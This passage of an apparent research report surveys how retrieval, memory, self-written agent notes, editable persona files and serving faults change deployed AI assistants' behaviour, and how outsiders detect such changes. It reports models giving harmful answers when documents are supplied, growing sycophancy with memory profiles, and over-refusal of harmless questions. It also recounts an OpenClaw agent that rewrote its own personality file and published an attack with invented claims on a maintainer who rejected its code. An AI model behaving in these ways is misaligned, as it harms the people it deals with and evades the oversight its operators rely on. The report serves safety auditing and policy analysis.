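| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

For Llama 3 8B, the safe sets contribute 0.947 × 7.9, or 7.5 percentage points, of the 9.2 total. Removing harmful documents would therefore reduce that total by less than a fifth. The last column may exaggerate how much harmful documents matter, because most of them were about malware, and the models may have been more willing to answer malware questions anyway.

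An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as using a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS to advise a driver on how to escape pursuit. In other cases it ignored the instruction and added dangerous details learned in training. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse a bare question, and that a request to summarize documents looks different enough that the model doesn't refuse. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that refusals can depend on the first few words of an answer, because an answer that opens by summarizing a source is already past the point where the model would normally refuse.

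The comparison changed the instruction along with the documents, so part of the effect could come from the instruction to answer from sources. But with the instruction fixed, unsafe answers became more common as the researchers added documents, so the documents must matter too. Gemma's low rate is misleading, because with retrieval it also refused 22% of harmless questions that the documents could have answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no effect, so the weakness depends on the model's weights. The models tested are old by now, and newer ones may have less of it. A company still can't assume that a refusal rate measured without retrieval applies to a product that uses retrieval.

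### Memory and agreement

OpenAI said that memory may have made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, but gave no measurements. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured the effect with real users. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave each student's history to five models and asked them for advice about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each conflict, forum members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint at this.

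The models answered each question in four conditions: with no history, with unrelated conversations of the same length, with the student's own conversations, and with a short memory profile that a model had written from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with unrelated chats | Change with own chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points | +45 points |
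| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | not listed | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not listed | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, the short profile had a far larger effect than the full conversations it came from, which suggests that the amount of information about the user isn't what matters most. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have had more influence than the facts. Their experiment can't separate the two, since no model received the profile or the instruction alone. Even unrelated conversations, which contained nothing about the user to agree with, made some models more agreeable.

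The Llama results are the least reliable because long histories often made that model write nonsense, so the researchers had to leave out 38% of the students' histories and 55% of the unrelated ones. They also had to build their own memory profiles, since companies don't give researchers access to their chatbots' memory features. The figures therefore show how a simple memory feature can affect these models, and commercial features may do better or worse. GPT-5.1's result shows that a memory profile doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic.

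Jain and colleagues also checked whether two of the models slanted political explanations toward the user's views. Conversation history alone had no significant effect. The slant increased, by at most half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could correctly infer the user's politics.

### Opinions that move with the conversation

A long context can change what a model says it believes, even if it contains no information about the user. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked the question again. Some models debated another model for ten rounds or read its arguments for the opposite view. Others read up to 80,000 words by political writers or did research on the web. The team also measured behavior by giving models tasks with tools in which each choice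 implied an opinion. The table shows how often the answer or the choice changed.

| Activity | GPT-5, opinion | GPT-5, choice | Claude Sonnet 4, opinion | Claude Sonnet 4, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion by another model | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Web research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

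Reading changed Grok 4's opinions most, by 27.2%. In conversations where one model tried to persuade the other, stated opinions changed within the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation continued. A tester who asked only for opinions would have thought the effect had leveled off.

Some of these changes must be noise. GPT-5's political opinions seem to have had little noise, given its figure of 1.7% after web research, though its choices may have had more. The debates used different questions, about moral dilemmas and borderline requests that some models accept and others refuse. Opinions on these are probably easier to change than a refusal to help with something plainly dangerous.

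A changed opinion normally disappears when the conversation ends, so it isn't a break as defined here. It can become one if the system saves the new opinion, or a summary of the discussion that led to it, and loads it into every later conversation. The change would then affect the assistant only for that user, and the company's tests would never detect it because they start with an empty memory.

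### Agents that learn from their own work

Some agents are designed to write down what worked after each task and retrieve those notes when a similar task comes up. This improves performance without training, but it can also weaken refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent that used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through a standard set of programming problems three times and collect strategies. They then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. It produced the harmful program in 0.6% of cases without the notes and 20.6% with them, so many of its failures to refuse didn't lead to a working program.

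The same researchers wrote 40 short histories of past jobs in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which some action had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly repeated that action. In one case, past patients had liked being reassured, so the agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers designed the histories to encourage this mistake, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in real use.

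Neither experiment shows whether the content of the notes caused the change or just the longer context. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this with a control. Their agents collected notes from harmless web and household tasks and then received harmful requests. In a third condition, the researchers removed the notes and made the instructions longer by the same amount. These are the harmful-compliance rates on one of the web tests:

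| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone had almost no effect, so the content of the notes must be responsible. Claude's rise of five points could be chance, but in a related experiment with a fixed set of notes, all seven models became less safe on all three tests. In agents that kept adding notes as they worked, compliance with harmful requests rose early and stayed high, and retrieving more notes at a time increased it further.

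Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the notes described how to carry out a task, sometimes including a step, such as lighting a fire, that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. This resembles what Qi and colleagues found with harmless fine-tuning, where examples of compliance weakened refusals. But part of the increase in unsafe responses came from the agent becoming more capable rather than more willing. In 39% of Claude's cases on the household test, the notes mainly helped the agent write its commands in the right format, so it could complete harmful tasks that it had previously tried and failed to complete.

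In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler failures, such as giving a person's private details to somebody who doesn't need them. They built a simulated personal assistant with a fictional user's emails, finances and health records, and let it change its own instructions, memory or tools while doing ordinary jobs. They then switched off further changes and compared the assistant with a copy that had never changed anything. In each model and each of the three conditions, they found cases where the changed assistant failed and the copy didn't.

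These cases show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The team kept only safety tests that the unchanged copy had passed, and reworded tasks up to five times in search of failures, as red-teamers do. One of the three models tested, Kimi K2.5, also did all the judging. Still, the changed agents completed more tasks in nearly every comparison, so companies will keep building them.

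Removing the notes should reverse the damage, because the weights have not changed. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), the rate of harmful answers fell substantially when the researchers removed a memory they had filled with the results of earlier bad experience. Deleting a file is enough here, whereas undoing the effects of fine-tuning takes more training. It is harder to know which notes to delete, since each note in Zhao and colleagues' experiments looked harmless.

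### The agent that attacked a maintainer

An agent's personality can also be stored in a file that the agent can edit. In OpenClaw, this file is called SOUL.md. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as holding the agent's core truths, personality traits and safety boundaries.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to take responsibility for new code. Willison (2026) notes that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts that the agent had researched his past work, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologized.

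The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and published its SOUL.md, which is reproduced in Shambaugh's later post about the operator. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, push back against people who try to intimidate it, and support free speech. It also contains a rule against being an asshole, and none of its instructions call for personal attacks. It ends with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is.

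It isn't clear who wrote the combative lines. The operator claims to have given the agent very little guidance and not to know when two of the lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", appeared or changed. Shambaugh points out that some lines contain spelling mistakes typical of a person, while others look like AI writing. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. If the agent did act on its own, he thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the file and the agent added to it.

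Shambaugh's account of the attack is first-hand, but the rest depends on an unidentified operator who has a reason to play down their own role. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so the weights may have changed along with the file. Without a record of earlier versions, nobody can tell whether the agent's behavior changed suddenly or would have been the same on its first day. Running the published file with each model on the same rejected contribution would at least show how much depended on the weights.

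*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* didn't allow its agents to write to their own SOUL.md, to prevent the personality drift that it says Shambaugh documented. Shambaugh himself treats drift as only one possible explanation. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent's file has much the same opening but ends with an instruction not to modify it. Removing write permission is more reliable, because it prevents changes even if the model ignores the instruction.

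### Can a file hold a trait in place?

If a trait exists only in a file that the agent can edit, the agent's own edits can change or remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that each session has a 1% chance of changing a particular rule. The chance that the rule survives 100 sessions is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Even rare edits add up over the life of an agent that runs every day, and they may go unnoticed. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another agent system, reports that the system has no way to detect this kind of drift. Its coordinating program assigns work partly by agents' names, so an agent called "code-reviewer" might keep receiving code to review after edits to its file had turned it into a general assistant.

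Locking the file and recording every version would solve much of this. A locked file also has one advantage over post-training, because it stays the same when the operator replaces the model. But how the new model acts on the file's text depends on its weights, as Cao's experiments with personas showed.

Stored experience can also make behavior more stable. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 50 harmful tasks along with the harmless ones and controlled what went into memory. When the notes recorded only successful completions of the harmful tasks, the agents complied with harmful requests more and more often. When the notes included refusals, most of that increase disappeared, even if the notes also recorded completions. But the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had become too ready to refuse.

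The researchers chose which outcomes the agents would remember. A deployed agent would store what it had actually done, so one that refuses most harmful requests would store mainly refusals, and one that complies would store harmful tasks it had completed. Memory might then widen a difference in safety that began in the weights.

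## How a changed layer is identified and disclosed

When an assistant's behavior suddenly changes, its developer can compare the old and new systems one layer at a time. Outsiders usually see only the answers, so they can often tell that something changed but can rarely tell which layer it was.

### Restoring one layer at a time

The developer restores the old version of one layer at a time, leaving the rest of the new system unchanged, and measures the trait again on the same test inputs. It might first restore the old prompt, then return to the new prompt and restore the old weights, and so on through the scaffold and the serving setup. If restoring a layer brings the rate back down, that layer is at least part of the cause.

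This requires old copies of everything. Weights and prompts are easy to keep, but search results and notes about users change from day to day, so a tester has to save the complete context of each request and replay it later. Training changes are the most expensive to check because, if the new weights are responsible, finding the reward signal or dataset that made the difference means retraining the model without it.

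Engineers can search a prompt in the same way by removing one line at a time, as Anthropic did to find the word limits that had made Claude Code worse. A 20-line prompt needs 21 measurements, one with the full prompt and 20 with a different line missing each time.

This kind of search can mislead when two changes affect each other. Suppose a company releases new weights and a new prompt on the same day, and the harmful-compliance rate rises from 4% to 20%. The company then measures all four combinations (the figures are invented):

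| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 4% | 5% |
| New weights | 6% | 20% |

Restoring only the old prompt lowers the rate from 20% to 6%, so the prompt seems to cause 14 of the 16 extra points. Restoring only the old weights lowers it to 5%, so the weights seem to cause 15. Those shares add up to 29 points, almost twice the actual rise. Yet before the release, each change looked nearly harmless. Alone, the new prompt added one point and the new weights added two. Most of the rise comes from the combination. If $W'$ and $S'$ are the new weights and prompt, the size of the combined effect is

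$$R(W', S') - R(W', S) - R(W, S') + R(W, S)$$

or 20 − 6 − 5 + 4 = 13 points. There is no single guilty layer, and the company could repair the system by restoring either one.

Restoring one layer at a time can also miss the cause when two changes have the same effect. If the new prompt alone and the new weights alone would each raise the rate to 19%, restoring the old version of either one barely lowers the rate, so neither appears to be the cause. The same can happen within a prompt when two lines give the same instruction, because deleting one leaves the other in place.

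Measuring every combination avoids both mistakes, but the number of combinations doubles with each change, so ten edited prompt lines would have 1,024. Combined effects are also harder to measure than single rates. With 1,000 requests for each combination in the table, the 13-point estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a combined effect of three points could be chance.

OpenAI says it often tests many small adjustments to a model's training separately, then combines them and evaluates the result. Each change in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked beneficial by itself. A final evaluation can catch a harmful combination only if it measures the trait that changed, and OpenAI's didn't measure sycophancy.

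### When only the serving changed

A developer who restores the weights, prompt and scaffold may still not find the fault, because it can be in the machines that run the model. Three such faults overlapped at Anthropic in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Share of requests | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for longer contexts | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released September 4, in place everywhere by September 18 |
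| Unlikely tokens received high probabilities | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | September 2 |
| The most probable token sometimes disappeared | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The misrouting affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of being affected. The requests weren't actually independent, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. As a result, some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The fault was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking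 at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the long-context servers ran the same weights as the ordinary ones, so the other two faults are clearer evidence that behavior can change while the weights, prompt and scaffold stay the same. In one of them, a setting meant to improve performance made the model occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.

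On Google's chips, Anthropic's model computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. The steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for requests with a temperature of zero, the setting at which the model should always choose the most probable token. In August 2025, it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed.

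But the workaround had been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Restoring the old code would have shown that the August rewrite triggered the fault, even though the defective routine was older. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic replaced the approximate routine with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

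Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the faults. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live service, since a test on a correctly configured server can't detect misrouting.

These reports concern the quality of answers, and Anthropic gives no refusal rates. A serving fault could still affect safety in principle. Qi and colleagues found that refusals can depend on the first few words of an answer, so losing the most probable first token might occasionally turn a refusal into compliance.

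Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident page for the service, reported on September 12 that the company had identified the causes. Users received the full post-mortem on September 17, 43 days after the first fault began.

### Changed behavior or lost ability?

Outsiders have tried to track such changes since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou (*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*) gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The researchers also checked the March version's written reasoning on eight numbers and found it mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions.

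These results could reflect a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. The June version wrote out its reasoning less often when asked, and a model that skips the steps may get a question wrong that it could still solve. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, regardless of its arithmetic ability. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The marks made the code fail the researchers' automatic check, but a user could delete them.

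The new marks still cause a serious failure for a company whose software runs the code automatically. The objection is to treating the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The study also didn't show a silent change, because OpenAI openly labeled the March and June models as different versions.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An outsider can test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same system without judging their quality. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that needs only the text of the answers. An auditor can use it to compare a service's answers with those generated from openly released weights, or with the same service's answers from a month earlier.

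In the main experiments, the auditor picks 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia. The auditor collects an average of ten answers per prompt from the reference model and ten from the service, or about 250 from each, with a limit of 50 tokens per answer. The next step is to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Apart from a scaling factor, the test statistic is

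$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average number of matches between two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the average between two answers from the service, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average between one of each. If the systems are the same, the three averages should be about equal and $D$ should be close to zero. Suppose reference answers match one another at 12 positions, the service's answers match at 15, and mixed pairs match at 9. Then $D$ is 12 + 15 − 18, or 9.

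To check whether 9 is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can pool all 500 answers, split them at random into two groups, and recompute $D$, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of at least 9, the auditor concludes that the systems differ.

The test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% for models they had compressed to lower numerical precision or altered to leave a hidden watermark in their text. The test was much weaker at detecting when weights had been converted from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after only 42 training steps. Fine-tuning on code also measurably changed the model's continuations of Wikipedia text, which fits the spread of trained habits described in earlier sections, though a detectable difference in wording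 needn't involve a trait that anyone cares about.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses through which software sends requests to a particular model) run by nine companies. All offered Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. They compared each endpoint with both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of those weights and flagged it only if it differed from both in at least half of ten repetitions. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance should account for less than one flagged endpoint, but they flagged 11. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia task, the output of its Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

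Even the most expensive audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says the company didn't see the results before publication. A difference in behavior also doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. On a set of programming tasks, differences in $D$ accounted for only about 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy.

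### Cheaper alarms

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit cheap enough to repeat every hour. The auditor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Those probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the auditor compares averages over several requests. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. In experiments on small open models, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only about 23% of the endpoints the researchers reached on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities.

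The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

None of the suspected changes affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which the researchers watched for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate across all providers, about six changes would be expected in that time. If changes occurred independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%, so these endpoints seem to have been unusually stable.

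A later method needs only the returned words. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. Even at temperature zero, where the model should give the same answer every time, tiny numerical differences between requests can make either token win. Any small change to the weights is likely to break the tie. The auditor sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and sends each prompt three times for every later check of the service.

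Over 23 days, this method found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. One had a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, Together AI's changelog recorded that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would now go to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The causes of the other seven are less certain, though two may have involved a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

Both methods can detect a change but can't identify which layer caused it, because a new prompt, further training, a different chip and a faulty server can all change the same probabilities. Detecting a change is most useful as a reason to run a slower test of the traits that matter, such as the refusal rate.

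### Changes that affect only some requests

Model substitution is easier to detect when it affects every request than when it affects only a few. *Are You Getting What You Pay For? (2025)* describes the problem of a provider advertising one model and, intentionally or not, serving a smaller, compressed, fine-tuned or entirely different one. A provider could do this for only a tenth of its requests to save money while leaving most answers unchanged.

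According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, earlier tests struggle to detect substitutions because honest providers also differ in temperature, default prompts, and how strongly they discourage repetition. After the company's researchers adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to allow for these differences, it had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. The same was true of a test that compares each answer with many answers from a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes that test as typically using one answer from the service and 100 from the copy for each prompt.

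TokenRhythm's alternative measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. The auditor adjusts one temperature for the whole batch to correct for most differences that affect every answer, then counts the answers that are still too surprising. In 13 of 16 settings, the method caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. Its highest false-alarm rate across 26 endpoints that served the advertised model was 6.9%. But in one setting it never caught a 10% substitution by an older model in the same family. The method also needs a copy of the advertised weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

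The method treats a default system prompt as legitimate variation, so it could miss the kind of edit that made Grok talk about South Africa. A more sensitive method would detect that edit, but it would also flag a harmless change of chips, so the auditor has to decide in advance which changes matter.

For closed models that hide most of their reasoning, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking the short reasoning summaries that some services return. It argues that tests based only on answers or writing style often fail when a provider substitutes models in realistic ways.

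### What a fixed version leaves open

Many providers offer fixed model versions, often with a date or number in the name, so that customers can keep using the same model after a newer one appears. In the expression $P_v(y \mid W, S, C)$, a fixed version is meant to keep the weights $W$ the same. Customers who send requests straight to the model also supply the system prompt $S$ and most of the context $C$, so they can keep those fixed too. This protected software companies that used Claude through Anthropic's API in the spring of 2026, when changes to the prompt and scaffold made Claude Code worse.

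The serving setup $v$ can still change. Sonnet 4 kept its name throughout the faults of August 2025. A provider can also retire a version or redirect its name, as Together AI did with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that a fixed version signals that the model will stay the same, but users have had no practical way to verify this. Their monitoring detected no change in the dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, which gives some support for OpenAI's practice.

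People who use a finished product such as ChatGPT or Grok on X have much less control, because the company chooses the prompt, memory and retrieval. A stable API version is weak evidence that those layers have stayed the same.

### What the law counts as a change

European and Californian rules focus on models, but many of the failures described in earlier sections began in the software around the models. The table gives the most natural reading of the European code of practice and California's SB 53, but these readings are not court rulings.

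| What the company changes | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through further training | Counts if it may materially change a systemic risk | Counts if the modification is substantial |
| Memory or retrieval | Can count if it may materially change a systemic risk | Probably doesn't count |
| System prompt | Can count, but a small edit rarely would | Probably doesn't count |

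The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm. Providers can choose to follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. After that, providers run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or the tools available to the model. They must also review their safety framework if a model has developed "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities" that affect its systemic risks.

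A propensity is close to what this report calls a trait, so the duty depends on the effect of a change, not on the layer where it began. The chapter says it applies to models and not AI systems, but it also says risk assessments should consider the system architecture and other software that providers can reasonably foresee. Adding web search to a model that lacks dangerous knowledge could therefore count, because retrieval might supply it, but an instruction to write shorter answers almost certainly wouldn't. Flattery would count only if it materially changed a systemic risk, which is a high bar for most changes in personality.

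The code also requires more reporting to regulators than to users. Providers give the European AI Office their safety framework and report the measures they have taken. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that they must submit a safety report on the model before its release and update it as risks change. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* separately commits them to keeping the model's technical documentation up to date. None of these commitments requires a public notice each time a prompt changes.

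California's law requires more public disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (Mayer Brown, 2025). According to the National Law Review, a frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Every developer of such a model must publish these reports, but the most demanding duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

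California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) doesn't define "substantially modified", but its wording suggests changes to the weights. The computing total that makes something a frontier model includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Editing a prompt or adding a memory file uses no training compute and doesn't change the model. An older California law on training data, described in SB 53's introduction, covers a substantial modification to an AI "system or service". The legislature could have used that wording, which fits a whole product more naturally, but SB 53's reporting duty uses "frontier model".

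A company could also dispute whether a training change is substantial. Each major GPT-4o update involved new post-training, but the act sets no threshold for when such an update qualifies. An earlier draft would have let California's Attorney General refine the act's definitions through regulations. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that under the final version, the state's Department of Technology only recommends to the legislature what to change. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the unredacted version for five years.

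New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also regulates frontier models, so the distinction between a model and the product around it will matter under that law.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, before the memory bug appeared in Claude Code that March, but on this reading the bug required no new report. The law also wouldn't have required reports for Grok's prompt edits or Anthropic's serving faults, had it applied when they occurred in 2025. The GPT-4o update is less clear-cut. The layers that companies can change most quickly and easily are therefore the least likely to trigger a public report.

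### Prompts, release notes and system cards

Voluntary records fill part of this gap. A system card, the report a company publishes with a major new model, usually has the most information about safety tests. OpenAI says it describes its safety testing in system cards for major launches. Readers can use these cards as a starting point for measuring a model's traits, but smaller updates can change those traits without a new card.

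Release notes appear more often and usually contain less information. OpenAI didn't actively announce the April 2025 GPT-4o update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes hadn't described the changes in enough detail. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Users know what to look for if a release note describes a model as friendlier, but a researcher also needs the date of the change, the layer that changed, and test results from before and after.

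Published prompts are the most exact of these records, since anyone can compare two versions word by word and run both on the same questions. But they cover only one layer, and only if the company publishes the text the product uses. xAI's public prompt history omitted a line that the company later blamed for Grok's behavior in July 2025. Even a complete history wouldn't show a new reward signal, a changed memory profile or a misconfigured server.

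Post-mortems can cover any layer and explain how changes combined, but companies write them after something has gone wrong and decide what to include. Anthropic published the shares of traffic that were misrouted, but not the shares affected by the other two serving faults. A plain changelog can be more useful to outsiders. Together AI's entry gave the date, January 29, and the names of both models, which was enough for researchers to match it to a change they had already detected.
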